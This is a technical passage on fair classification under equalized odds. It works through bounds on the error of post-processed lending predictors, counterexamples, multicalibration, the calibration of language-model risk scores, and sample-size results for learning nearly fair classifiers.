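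Tang and Zhang remark that a corrected predictor performs at best as well as the base predictor did in its weakest group, and often worse. In the lending example, the corrected error equals the base predictor's error in group 1. For the two equal groups with rates of (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.8), correction raises the error in both.

### How much of the allowance a correction can use

The following examples show that the lemma's bound on the increase in error cannot be tightened to a fraction of the discrimination, such as half. They are new calculations, not published results.

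Suppose that half of each group would repay, and that a lender predicts perfectly for the 95% of applicants in the majority but has rates of (0.2, 0.8) for the 5% in the minority. The base predictor is wrong about a fifth of the minority, or 1% of all applicants. Under equalized odds, both groups must be at the same point in the minority's parallelogram, where the lowest possible error is 0.20. The table compares this lender with one whose groups have swapped rates.

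| | Lender with weak predictions for the minority | Lender with weak predictions for the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Rates for the 95% majority | (0, 1) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Rates for the 5% minority | (0.2, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| Base error | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Discrimination | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Error of the best correction | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bound | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Excess error as a share of discrimination | 95% | 5% |

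Both lenders end up at (0.2, 0.8), but the first has to move 95% of its applicants there and the second only 5%. The excess error is 0.2 times the share of applicants in the group that started with perfect predictions.

If the lemma multiplied discrimination by 0.9, it would guarantee the first lender an error of at most 0.19, which is impossible. Shrinking the minority to 1% rules out every factor below 0.99, and smaller minorities rule out factors even closer to 1, so no factor below 1 works for every distribution. However, if both groups contain some repayers and some defaulters, D and R add up to less than 1, so the excess error is less than the discrimination whenever the discrimination is positive.

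Balanced labels simplify the arithmetic but are not essential. If only 10% of each group would repay, the first lender would refuse everyone, with an error of 0.10, instead of moving everybody to (0.2, 0.8). But with minority rates of (0.05, 0.95), the best common point has an error of 0.05, and the excess error is again 95% of the discrimination.

The bound is also informative only when it is below the share of the rarer label, because always predicting the more common label achieves an error equal to that share without discriminating. If 10% of applicants would repay, the bound adds nothing once the base predictor's error and discrimination sum to 0.10 or more.

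When one group is better on both rates, D + R equals that group's share of applicants, so group sizes determine how much of the allowance the correction can use. When each group is better on a different rate, repayment rates matter too. In one example, 10,000 applicants are split equally between two groups. In group 0, 98% would default and the base predictor has rates of (0, 0.9), so it wrongly refuses 10 of the 100 repayers. In group 1, 98% would repay and the rates are (0.1, 1), so it wrongly approves 10 of the 100 defaulters and makes no other mistakes in either group.

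The best common point is (1/11, 10/11). The corrected predictor makes about 909 mistakes instead of 20, and the bound is 1,020. The excess error is about 89% of the discrimination, even though neither group is small. The correction adds so much error because it misclassifies some of the 4,900 defaulters in group 0 and the 4,900 repayers in group 1, all of whom the base predictor classified correctly.

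### Partial corrections and a limit from the other direction

A lender can also remove only part of the discrimination by choosing at random, for each applicant, between the base predictor and the optimal derived predictor. If it uses each half the time, every rate ends up halfway between its old and new values, so the discrimination halves and the error rises by half as much as it would if all the discrimination were removed. In the lending example, this gives a discrimination of 0.05 and an error of 0.215. For any mix of the two predictors, the error rises by at most the amount of discrimination removed.

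Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, prove a limit in the other direction. They show how accurate any classifier can be if its discrimination is at most some budget ε. Let m be the share of the rarer label among all applicants, sₐ the share of applicants in group a, and dₐ the largest difference between true and false positive rates that any classifier can achieve in that group. Rewritten in terms of error, their theorem is

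error ≥ m(1 − dₐ) − (1 − sₐ)ε, for each of the two groups.

When the budget is zero, the group with the smaller d sets the limit, no matter how few people belong to it. As the budget grows, the limit given by each group falls at a rate equal to the other group's share of applicants.

For derived predictors, the only available features are the base output and the group, so dₐ is just the difference between the base predictor's two rates. In group 1 of the lending example, this is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, and the limit becomes

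error ≥ 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.7ε = 0.25 − 0.7ε.

This is 0.25 for a budget of 0, 0.215 for 0.05 and 0.18 for 0.1. These values equal the errors of the optimal derived predictor, the half-and-half mixture and the base predictor, respectively. No correction of the lender's outputs within a budget of 0.05 has a lower error than the mixture. The 0.7 is group 0's share of applicants, which is also D + R in the sharper bound.

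### Equal opportunity

Under equal opportunity, only the gap in true positive rates enters the bound. The lender can close this gap by withdrawing a random share of the approvals in the group with the higher rate. This also lowers that group's false positive rate, so the only added mistakes are refusals of people who would repay. The excess error is therefore at most R times the gap, regardless of how good the base predictor is.

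In the lending example, this limit is 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035. Withdrawing one in eight of group 0's approvals closes the gap and raises the error by about 0.031. The best correction approves more people in group 1 instead and raises the error by 0.025.

That second method explains why a small group affects the two criteria so differently. Under equal opportunity, the lender can keep its decisions for the better-served group and approve more people in the other group. The only added mistakes are approvals of defaulters in the other group, so the excess error cannot exceed those defaulters' share of all applicants.

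For the lender that predicts perfectly for 95% of applicants, the best correction under equal opportunity approves everyone in the 5% minority. This raises the error from 0.01 to 0.025, whereas the best correction under equalized odds raises it to 0.20. Equalized odds rules out approving the whole minority because the minority's false positive rate would be 1 and the majority's would be 0.

### Unequal costs

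The bound extends to lenders for whom a bad loan costs more than a mistaken refusal. Let a wrong approval cost c₁ and a wrong refusal c₂. Moving to the target changes the same rates as before, so each part of the sharper bound only needs its own cost:

excess cost ≤ c₁ × D × (gap in false positive rates) + c₂ × R × (gap in true positive rates).

The increase in expected cost is at most the larger of the two error costs times the discrimination. If a wrong approval costs 2 and a wrong refusal costs 1, the base predictor in the lending example has an expected cost of 0.245 per applicant, and the best correction has 0.35. The increase of 0.105 again equals the sharper bound, while the simpler bound is 0.2.

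With the 82/18 cost ratio that Hardt and colleagues used for credit scores, the base predictor costs about 0.411 per applicant and the target about 0.606. Refusing everyone costs 0.5 and is now the best correction. The bound still holds, but a lender who minimized this cost under equalized odds would stop lending.

*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) allows any loss that is a weighted sum of the groups' true and false positive rates, so the penalty for a mistake can also depend on the applicant's group. The argument for the bound also covers this case, as long as no penalty is negative, because each penalty multiplies only the change in its own group's rate.

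### More than two groups

Woodworth and colleagues define discrimination for two groups. With more groups, the target takes the highest false positive rate and the lowest true positive rate in any group. The proof that a group can reach the target applies to each group separately, so it still works. No rate gets worse by more than the largest gap between any two groups, and the shares of applicants still add up to 1. The lemma therefore holds for any number of groups if discrimination is defined as that largest gap.

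Dividing a group into subgroups cannot lower this measure, because the group's rate is an average of the subgroups' rates. A lender that checks narrower groups may therefore find a higher bound for the same base predictor.

Mozannar and colleagues, who use the lemma to learn from privatized group data, instead measure discrimination as the largest gap between one reference group and any other group. This makes no difference with two groups, but with three the bound can fail. In the following example, also a new calculation, half of each group would repay.

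| Group | Share of applicants | False positive rate | True positive rate | Gap from reference group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second group | 1% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Everyone else | 98% | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The base predictor's error is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.003, and its discrimination measured against the reference group is 0.1, so the supposed bound is 0.103. But the common point has to lie in the second group's parallelogram, so the best correction has an error of 0.2, almost twice that bound. The largest gap, between the second group and everyone else, is 0.2, which gives a valid bound of 0.203.

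The reference group's rates lie between those of the other two groups, so each group's gap from the reference is smaller than the gap between those two. If either of them were the reference, the measured discrimination would be 0.2 and the bound would hold.

Jiang and Dobriban use the fact that all pairs of groups are within δ of each other on a given rate exactly when every group is within δ/2 of some common value. This explains the factor of two, because if we know only that every group is within δ of the reference group, two groups can be 2δ apart. Doubling the discrimination term is therefore always enough, and the example shows that a much smaller factor would not always be enough.

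This affects the constants in Mozannar and colleagues' theorem but not its form. One of their lemmas bounds the gap between any two true groups using the difference between the highest and lowest rates in the privatized data, but a later step uses the largest gap from the reference group instead. Doubling that gap fixes the step and changes a factor of 5 in the theorem to 10. The theorem then covers the worst pair of groups, as the bound on the correction's error requires. Their experiment compared only two groups, men and women, so the problem does not arise there.

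### Faulty group records and other kinds of prediction

The lemma assumes that the lender knows the true rates in each group. Awasthi and colleagues proved that, in a special case, a correction based on partly wrong group records has no higher error than the correction based on accurate records, so the original bound still applies.

The special case requires two groups of equal size with balanced labels and a base predictor that is better than chance in both. Each record must be wrong with the same probability, at most one half. The independence condition from their result on discrimination must also hold.

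This happens because wrong records mix the groups and make the base predictor look less discriminatory than it is, so the lender changes it less. Suppose the lender's two groups were the same size, with rates of (0.1, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.7) as before, and a fifth of the records were wrong. The groups would appear to have rates of (0.12, 0.78) and (0.18, 0.72). A correction based on these figures would leave discrimination of about 0.036. It would raise the error from 0.20 to about 0.232, while the full correction would raise it to 0.25.

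Awasthi and colleagues first conjectured that the result would hold without the balance condition, but then found counterexamples. In their experiments, these exceptions were rare and mostly negligible when the records were only moderately wrong.

The bound is harder to extend beyond yes-or-no predictions because its proof depends on two rates that determine both a group's error and its contribution to discrimination. Tang and Zhang point out that predictions with many classes or continuous values have no equally convenient measure of how far they violate equalized odds. General measures of statistical dependence exist, but it is unclear how to translate them into properties of the data, and nobody has an explicit formula for how accuracy changes as the violation shrinks.

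## Why the corrected predictor can be far from the best fair one

Lemma 4 compares a corrected predictor with the base predictor it came from. A lender who has to satisfy equalized odds may care more about how the corrected predictor compares with the best fair classifier, the most accurate of all classifiers that satisfy equalized odds, including those that use the features X directly. This classifier is always at least as accurate as the optimal derived predictor, because a derived predictor is itself computed from the features, the group and chance. But the best fair classifier can be much more accurate. Woodworth and colleagues constructed a distribution on which an almost perfect fair classifier exists but the best correction does no better than a coin flip.

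### A correction no better than guessing

Example 1 in the paper has a single yes-or-no feature X, which we can think of as whether the applicant repaid an earlier loan. The label is whether the applicant would repay this one, and half of all applicants would. The group A matches the label with probability 1 − ε and X matches it with probability 1 − 2ε, for any ε between 0 and 1/4. X and A are independent among people with the same label. With ε = 0.05, A matches the label 95% of the time and X matches it 90% of the time. The numbers for 10,000 applicants are as follows.

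| Group | X | Would repay | Would default | Probability of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4,275 | 25 | 0.994 |
| 1 | 0 | 475 | 225 | 0.679 |
| 0 | 1 | 225 | 475 | 0.321 |
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 4,275 | 0.006 |

The most accurate classifier approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay, which is everybody in group 1 and nobody in group 0. Its output therefore equals A. It makes 500 mistakes, an error of 0.05. Its true and false positive rates are both 1 in group 1 and both 0 in group 0, so its discrimination is 1, the highest possible value.

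With a base predictor like this, both groups' parallelograms collapse onto the diagonal, so any point they share has the form (x, x). Half of all applicants would repay, so every correction that satisfies equalized odds has an error of 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5, whatever x is. Requiring only equal opportunity doesn't lower the error, because each group's point must still lie on the diagonal.

A lender who ignored the group and approved everyone with X = 1 would have a false positive rate of 0.1 and a true positive rate of 0.9 in both groups. This satisfies equalized odds with an error of 0.10. No fair classifier has a lower error here, because only X distinguishes applicants within a group. In each group, a classifier can therefore achieve only the false and true positive rates in a parallelogram with a corner at (0.1, 0.9), and that corner has the lowest error.

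Lemma 4 gives an upper bound of 0.05 + 1 = 1.05 on the corrected predictor's error, which is useless because no error can exceed 1. The sharper bound, which weights each gap by the applicants it affects, is also useless, at 1.00.

The example is extreme, since 95% of one group would repay and only 5% of the other. It is also sensitive to small changes in how often X matches the label. If X matched 96% of the time, the most accurate classifier would be X itself, with an error of 0.04 and nothing to correct. If X matched 94% of the time, the most accurate classifier would be A, and correcting it would raise its error to 0.5.

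Lemma 4 limits this kind of failure when discrimination is small. Suppose the base predictor is the most accurate classifier, fair or unfair. The best fair classifier then has at least the base predictor's error, and the corrected predictor has at most that error plus the discrimination, so their errors differ by at most disc(h). If the base predictor is not the most accurate, this bound grows by the amount its error exceeds the minimum. In the earlier lending example, the base error was 0.18 and the corrected error was 0.25. If no classifier could beat 0.18, a fair classifier built from the features could reduce the corrected error by at most 0.07. This is one reason Woodworth and colleagues recommend limiting discrimination during training and correcting only what remains.

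### Numerical predictions from a restricted model

Woodworth and colleagues found that the problem also occurs when training minimizes hinge loss, which support vector machines use as a convex substitute for the 0-1 loss. On this distribution, the model with the lowest hinge loss again outputs A. With ε = 0.05, the best correction of that model has a hinge loss of 1, compared with 0.2 for predicting X.

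Squared loss is more promising. It penalizes the squared difference between a numerical prediction and the label, so the best unrestricted model outputs each applicant's probability of repaying. But a lender with limited data has to restrict the models it considers, and Example 2 shows that this restriction can discard the same information.

In one version of the example, a linear model may use only one feature. With ε = 0.05, the best such model is 0.9A + 0.05, which predicts 0.95 for everyone in group 1 and 0.05 for everyone in group 0. These predictions depend only on the group, so the best correction is to predict 0.5 for everyone, with a squared loss of 0.25. The model 0.8X + 0.1 satisfies equalized odds and has a squared loss of only 0.09.

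The other version allows both features but requires the absolute weights on X and A to add up to at most 1/2 − 2ε. Woodworth and colleagues prove that the correction fails here for ε between 0.08 and 0.25. With ε = 0.1, the weights can add up to 0.3, and the best model puts all 0.3 on A. The correction again has a squared loss of 0.25, while the fair model 0.3X + 0.35 has 0.1825. The paper bounds this fair model's loss for general ε by 1/16 + 3ε/2 + 3ε², but the last term should have a minus sign. The printed bound still holds, but it rises above 0.25 once ε exceeds about 0.104, so it no longer shows that the fair model is better.

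Even a small weight on X can make the corrected classifier as accurate as the best fair one. With ε = 0.05, which is outside the range of the proof, the weights can add up to 0.4, and the best model is about 0.379A + 0.021X + 0.3. Its scores are 0.700 and 0.679 in group 1, and 0.321 and 0.300 in group 0. The scores within each group differ by only 0.021, but cutoffs of 0.69 in group 1 and 0.31 in group 0 approve exactly the people with X = 1. The corrected classifier therefore has an error of 0.10, the lowest any fair classifier can achieve.

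### Correcting the true probabilities

Hardt and colleagues proved a result that seems to contradict these examples. The Bayes optimal score R* is the probability that an applicant repays given everything recorded about them:

R*(x, a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a).

They proved that, for every distribution and every loss on yes-or-no decisions, some best fair classifier can be derived from this score and the group alone. This holds for any fairness criterion that depends only on the joint statistics of prediction, label and group. A lender who knows the true probabilities can therefore ignore fairness during training, correct the score afterwards and still get a best fair classifier.

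Both results hold in Example 1. The last column of the table contains the Bayes optimal scores. A cutoff of 0.8 in group 1 separates 0.994 from 0.679, and a cutoff of 0.2 in group 0 separates 0.321 from 0.006. With these cutoffs, the lender approves exactly the people with X = 1, which is the best fair classifier. The base predictor A uses the same scores with a cutoff of 0.5 for everybody, so it approves people who score 0.994 or 0.679 and refuses people who score 0.321 or 0.006. The differences within each pair don't matter for accuracy alone, but they are the only information the lender can use under equalized odds, and nobody can recover them from the yes-or-no output.

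The fair cutoffs are still less accurate than A. A and X disagree about the 1,400 applicants in the middle rows of the table. A classifies 950 of them correctly and X classifies the other 450 correctly, so using X adds 500 mistakes.

A classifier that uses only the score and the group can imitate any fair classifier that uses the features. For an applicant in group a with score r, it draws the features of a random person from the same group with the same score, and makes the decision the fair classifier would make for that person. For example, suppose that half of the people in a group who score 0.7 have a long credit history, half have a high income, and the fair classifier approves only those with a long history. The imitation approves each person in the group who scores 0.7 with a probability of one half. Since 70% of both kinds would repay, it approves as many repayers and as many defaulters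 as the fair classifier does. It therefore has the same true and false positive rates in each group, and the same error.

This argument works only if the features carry no further information about repayment once we know the score and the group. The Bayes optimal score meets this condition, but a yes-or-no output generally does not. In Example 1, 86% of group 1 have X = 1. To imitate X from the output of A, we would approve a random 86% of group 1 and a random 14% of group 0. Repayers and defaulters in the same group would then be approved at the same rate, but that rate would differ between the groups, so the imitation would not satisfy equalized odds.

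### Training with the constraint

A lender could also search for a fair classifier directly, by minimizing error over functions of X and A that satisfy equalized odds. Tang and Zhang compared this with correcting the yes-or-no output of the most accurate unconstrained classifier. They proved (Theorem 7) that every pair of false and true positive rates the correction can reach under equalized odds is also available to constrained training, so with the same loss, constrained training does at least as well.

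The theorem also shows that correcting a predictor afterwards is equivalent to training under equalized odds with an additional constraint. Among people in the same group with the same base output, the final classifier must approve repayers and defaulters at the same rate. In Example 1, the base predictor approves everyone in group 1, so this constraint applies to the whole group. The classifier X violates it by approving 90% of the group's repayers and 10% of its defaulters. The correction therefore cannot produce X, although training under equalized odds alone can.

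Tang and Zhang regard their theorem as complementary to the result on Bayes optimal scores, since their theorem is about correcting a yes-or-no output rather than a probability. Correcting the true probabilities gives a predictor as good as the best that constrained training can produce.

The guarantee for constrained training depends on letting it choose randomized classifiers from a wide enough class. A corrected predictor may fall outside the base predictor's class, and it can beat every fair member of that class. In Tang and Zhang's example with one yes-or-no feature, a randomized correction was more accurate than any deterministic rule satisfying equalized odds. The theorem also compares ideal solutions for a known distribution, so it does not account for the difficulty of finding them from a limited sample.

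### How close a score has to be

No lender knows the true probabilities. Hardt and colleagues therefore also bounded the loss from using an approximate score R̂. They measure the approximation by the conditional Kolmogorov distance:

d(R̂, R*) = max over a, y and t of | P(R̂ > t | A = a, Y = y) − P(R* > t | A = a, Y = y) |.

To compute it, take the four populations defined by group and label, such as the repayers in group 0. For every cutoff t, compare the share of each population that scores above t under R̂ with the share under R*. The distance is the largest difference found. These shares are the true and false positive rates at each cutoff, so the distance measures how far apart the two scores' ROC curves can be at the same cutoff. Their theorem states that some correction of R̂ satisfies equalized odds and has

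error ≤ error(best fair classifier) + 2√2 · d(R̂, R*).

If no share differs by more than 0.02, the correction adds at most about 0.057 to the lowest possible error.

The argument behind Lemma 4 gives a smaller constant, although this calculation is not in either paper. Let the best fair classifier be at (x, y), and let d be the distance. With the same cutoffs, R̂ gives each group a false positive rate of at most x + d and a true positive rate of at least y − d. If the point (x + d, y − d) lies on or above the diagonal, both groups can reach it, so it can serve as the common target. Otherwise, a constant prediction is at least as good. Moving from (x, y) to this target adds at most d to the error, so the factor of 2√2 can be replaced by 1.

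Neither version is necessary for a good correction. Suppose that a lender halves every score in Example 1. The distance rises to 1, because everybody in group 1 used to score above 0.5 and now nobody does. But the order of the applicants hasn't changed, and halving the cutoffs gives the same decisions. The lender can rescale the scores in each group however it likes before correcting them, so the relevant distance is the smallest that any such rescaling achieves.

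A lender can check Lemma 4's guarantee about its own base predictor, because it can estimate that predictor's error and four group rates from past cases with known labels. The near-optimality theorem's guarantee about the best fair classifier depends instead on the distance to the true probabilities. The lender can't check this guarantee, since Woodworth and colleagues point out that for general distributions nobody can learn those probabilities from a finite sample.

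Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, found a weaker condition that a lender can meet with a realistic amount of data. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the people who score 0.7 have positive labels. It is multicalibrated if this remains true within many overlapping subsets of people. Their subsets include each group, the people whom each model in a chosen class would approve, and the members of each group whom each model would approve. If the score is multicalibrated on these subsets, and on some others that matter when groups overlap, correcting it gives a model nearly as accurate as the best fair one in the class.

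Example 1 shows why ordinary calibration is not enough. The score that gives 0.95 to group 1 and 0.05 to group 0 is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but correcting it leads to an error of 0.5. It is not multicalibrated with respect to X, because people in group 1 with X = 1 repay 99.4% of the time and those with X = 0 only 67.9%. A multicalibrated score has to give these two sets of people different values.

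The guarantee is strong only when the score's calibration error is very small. If the score's average calibration error can be as high as α in any of the subsets, the added error is at most 5α + 4√α. This is about 0.04 when α is 0.0001, but 0.45 when α is 0.01. Globus-Harris and colleagues also multiply each group's gap in false positive rates by the share of all people who are in the group and have negative labels. This makes their constraint loose for small groups, which Woodworth and colleagues wanted their definition of discrimination to avoid.

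### Whether the scores of current models are good enough

Cruz and Hardt report that counterexamples like those of Woodworth and colleagues did not arise in the census data they studied. They suggest that gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, produces scores close to the true probabilities on tabular data. They did not test images or text.

Newer models for tabular data also produce well-calibrated scores. *TabTune* (2025) evaluated tabular foundation models, which can make predictions on a new table without further training. One of them, TabPFN, had an expected calibration error between 0.027 and 0.047, meaning that its predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 3 to 5 percentage points on average. Fine-tuning another model, TabICL, made its calibration error three to four times larger. However, low calibration error is weak evidence that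 a correction will work well, because even the score in Example 1 that depends only on the group has zero calibration error.

Large language models are almost the opposite. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) found that their scores ranked people well but were badly calibrated, and that instruction tuning generally improved ranking but worsened calibration. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extended this to 316 prediction tasks from 31 tables, measuring ranking by AUC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. GPT-4o-mini had a median AUC of 0.72 and a median calibration error of 0.24. Its AUC was above 0.9 on some tasks and no better than chance on others, even within the same table.

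Many of the scores in that study were consistently too high or too low. This does little harm to a correction that chooses its cutoffs from labelled data, because the cutoffs can shift with the scores. Poor ranking does limit the correction. The models are now old, and the strongest of the four, GPT-4o, had a higher median AUC of 0.82, so current models may well rank people better. But only the ranking within groups helps the correction, and the AUC for the whole population can be high even when that ranking is poor. In Example 1, using A as the score gives an AUC of 0.95 overall but 0.5 within each group.

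Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, corrected language-model scores. They prompted each model for the probabilities of the label and the group, recalibrated these on labelled examples and trained a small fair classifier on the result. On the Adult income data, this replaced 97 input columns with four numbers. With fewer than 1,000 training examples, the four numbers gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the original columns did. With more data, the results from the four numbers stopped improving and the original columns gave the better trade-off. Xian and colleagues attribute this plateau to the information lost in reducing the columns to four numbers. They say the model's probabilities are sufficient for fair classification only if they are Bayes optimal, which they consider "unlikely in practice".

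Inaccurate scores can affect fairness as well as accuracy. The method in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) can guarantee exact fairness only if the underlying probabilities are optimal. Calibrating them first often but not always improved fairness, accuracy or both. For problems with more than two classes, *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) separates the risk of a corrected classifier into three parts: the gap between an auxiliary model and the true probabilities, the error from using a limited sample, and the error in estimated frequencies. Collecting more data for the correction reduces the last two but does not fix an inaccurate auxiliary model.

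Some newer work does not assume the true probabilities are known, but its guarantees are for other criteria. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) derives optimal decisions under sufficiency from scores that are calibrated in each group. Sufficiency requires repayment rates to be equal across groups among approved people, and also among refused people. For equalized odds, Example 1 shows that calibration in each group cannot guarantee a result close to the best fair classifier.

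A more direct check, suggested by Hardt and colleagues' proof, is for a lender to take applicants from the same group with nearly the same score and train a second model to predict repayment from their features. If the second model succeeds on new cases, the score omits information that a fairer or more accurate correction might use. If it fails, the score may be adequate, or the second model may be too weak to find what is missing.

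## How the bound is used in learning from limited or private data

Woodworth and colleagues proved Lemma 4 as one step in showing how a lender can learn a nearly fair classifier from a finite set of past loans. Mozannar and colleagues later extended their method to data in which people randomize their group membership before disclosing it. Both papers use the lemma to bound the error added by removing the discrimination that remains after training.

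### Checking a classifier on a sample

No sample can prove that a classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly. Even if the two groups' rates match among 10,000 past loans, the population rates almost certainly differ a little. Often the true positive rates in a sample can match only if the classifier approves every repayer or none of them. For example, if a sample contains two repayers from one group and three from the other, the true positive rate must be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second.

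Woodworth and colleagues therefore test whether a classifier has discrimination of at least some amount α. The test computes the discrimination in the sample and raises an alarm if it exceeds α/2. Their Lemma 1 concerns two cases. If the classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly, the test should stay silent, and if its discrimination is α or more, the test should raise the alarm. In each case, the test gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ as long as

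n > 16 · log(32/δ) / (α² · p).

Here n is the number of examples, log is the natural logarithm, and p is the share of the population in the rarest combination of group and label, such as repayers in group 1. The lemma gives no guarantee about classifiers whose discrimination is between 0 and α.

If α is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and the rarest combination makes up 5% of the population, the right-hand side is 16 × 6.46 / (0.01 × 0.05), so about 207,000 examples suffice. This number is conservative, since a rougher calculation with the normal approximation gives about 20,000, even if repayers in both groups are as rare as 5%. For the lender with groups of 70% and 30%, the rarest combination makes up 15% of applicants, so by the lemma, about 69,000 examples suffice.

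Each of the four rates is an average over one combination of group and label, so its sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of people in that combination, which is about np for the rarest one. Halving α quadruples the required sample, and halving p doubles it. Greater confidence requires a much smaller increase, since cutting δ from 5% to 0.5% adds only 36%.

Lemma 2 shows by the same reasoning that, once the sample exceeds a modest minimum size, the measured discrimination is within 2√(log(16/δ)/(np)) of the true discrimination with probability at least 1 − δ. For the lender, this bound is about 0.12 with 10,000 past loans, which is larger than its actual discrimination of 0.1. With 100,000 loans, the bound falls to about 0.04.

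### Training first, then correcting

The two-step procedure of Woodworth and colleagues splits the data, for simplicity into equal halves. In step one, the lender uses the first half to pick the classifier with the fewest mistakes among those in its model class whose measured discrimination is below a tolerance τ. The tolerance has to be positive because a classifier that is exactly fair in the population usually shows some discrimination in a sample. In step two, the lender uses the second half to choose the four approval probabilities of a derived predictor, again minimizing mistakes subject to a small tolerance for discrimination.

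Step one prevents the failure in the example where the most accurate classifier outputs the group, because that classifier fails the discrimination test. If the model class also contains the classifier that outputs the feature X, step one selects that classifier, and the final error is about 0.10 instead of 0.5.

The guarantee for step one is Lemma 3. Let h be the classifier that step one returns, and let g be the most accurate classifier in the model class that satisfies equalized odds exactly. Let V be the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, a measure of its complexity equal to the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Then, with high probability,

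error(h) ≤ error(g) + C₁ · √((V + log(1/δ)) / n)

disc(h) ≤ τ + C₂ · √((V + log(1/δ)) / (np)),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that the paper does not specify. This is the version in the paper's appendix. The main text omits p from the second line, but the proof needs it. The first line holds because g very probably passes the discrimination test, so h makes no more training mistakes than g does.

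Lemma 4 connects the two steps. If h* is the optimal derived predictor for h, the proof combines three inequalities:

error(final predictor) ≤ error(h*) + sampling error in step two

error(h*) ≤ error(h) + disc(h)

error(h) + disc(h) ≤ error(g) + the added terms from Lemma 3.

For example, suppose g has an error of 0.20, and step one returns a classifier with an error of 0.19 and a discrimination of 0.03. The classifier can have a lower error than g because step one allows some discrimination, while g has none. By Lemma 4, some correction removes the remaining discrimination with an error of at most 0.19 + 0.03 = 0.22. Without the lemma, there would be no guarantee that a correction keeps the error low.

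The result is Theorem 1, which again holds with high probability and has its own constants:

error(final predictor) ≤ error(g) + C₁ · √((V + log(1/δ)) / (np))

disc(final predictor) ≤ C₂ · √(log(1/δ) / (np)).

The bound on discrimination no longer depends on the complexity V. In exchange, the bound on error is looser, with np in the denominator where Lemma 3 had n. The p appears there because the discrimination left by step one depended on p, and Lemma 4 adds that discrimination to the error bound.

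The comparison with g can be weak. A deterministic classifier seldom satisfies equalized odds exactly, so in many model classes g is a constant classifier that approves or refuses everyone. The theorem then guarantees only that the final predictor is about as accurate as a constant classifier. Mozannar and colleagues compare their predictor with a more demanding standard, the best randomized mixture of classifiers in the class.

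### Why the second half of the data is needed

Step one searches a large class of classifiers for one that looks accurate and fair on a sample. The larger the class, the more likely it is that some classifier looks fair by chance. Step two starts from a single fixed classifier and chooses only four probabilities. However complicated that base classifier is, every predictor derived from it is a mixture of the 16 deterministic rules that map its output and the group to a decision. Step two also uses the second half of the data, which played no part in selecting the base classifier, so chance patterns in the first half do not carry over.

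Theorem 2 shows that this problem with step one is real. Woodworth and colleagues construct a class of N classifiers and a distribution on which step one, with probability at least 1/2, returns a classifier whose discrimination is at least

3 · log((N − 1)/5) / (4np).

To illustrate the construction, suppose that repayers in a small group make up 5% of applicants. One classifier misclassifies a random 5% of all applicants, so it is exactly fair. Each of 1,000 others misclassifies only a random 5% of the small group's repayers, so its discrimination is 0.05. Step one has 2,000 examples, about 100 of which are repayers from the small group.

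The fair classifier makes about 100 mistakes on this sample. Each of the others makes about five on average, but has a 0.7% chance of making none. With 1,000 such classifiers, the chance that at least one makes no mistakes is 99.9%. That classifier has a training error of zero and a measured discrimination of zero, so step one returns it. On fresh data, it would refuse about 5% of the small group's repayers.

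Woodworth and colleagues take Theorem 2 as a sign that Lemma 3 depends on the right quantities. Theorem 2 does prove that the discrimination left by step one can grow with the size of the class. But its lower bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the upper bound in Lemma 3 shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so for large samples the upper bound is many times the lower bound.

The two-step procedure needs a number of examples proportional to 1/(α²p) to guarantee a discrimination of at most α. Lemma 1 requires a number of the same order of magnitude just to detect discrimination of α.

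The factor of 1/p means that the rarest combination of group and label determines the sample size. If a group makes up 1% of applicants and 10% of its members would repay, its repayers are 0.1% of all applicants. The sample size in Lemma 1 for detecting a discrimination of 0.1 is then about 10 million. The lender could reduce this number by collecting more records from the small group.

The lender can also repeat the second step as more loans end, without retraining the model, because this step uses only the base output, the group and the label.

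### Making step one computable

The procedure uses data efficiently, but step one is computationally hard for almost any interesting model class because it minimizes the number of mistakes directly. The usual remedy is to fit a linear score with a convex loss, such as hinge loss. But for a numerical score, equalized odds requires the groups' true and false positive rates to match at every cutoff, and for most distributions only a constant linear score satisfies this.

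Learning can remain computationally hard even when fairness is required only at a single cutoff. If a certain problem about random logical formulas is hard, as Theorem 3 assumes, then no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a predictor whose hinge loss is within 1/8 of the best fair linear predictor's and whose decisions have discrimination below 1/8.

The proof puts a hard learning problem in one group. The other group is much larger and contains only two kinds of people, so predicting well for it is easy. The proof gives this easy group the same error rates that the best linear classifier has on the hard problem. An algorithm that predicts well for the easy group and nearly equalizes the rates must also predict well for the hard group, which the assumption rules out.

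Woodworth and colleagues propose a weaker criterion, equalized correlations, that makes training tractable. A score R satisfies it if

cov(R, A) · var(Y) = cov(R, Y) · cov(Y, A).

Equalized correlations requires that the score be correlated with the group only as much as its correlation with the label implies. For linear scores, this is a single linear constraint, so a convex loss remains easy to minimize. Equalized odds implies equalized correlations, and the two are equivalent for linear scores when the features, group and label are jointly Gaussian. Yes-or-no labels are never Gaussian, so for a lender using such labels, equalized correlations only approximates equalized odds.

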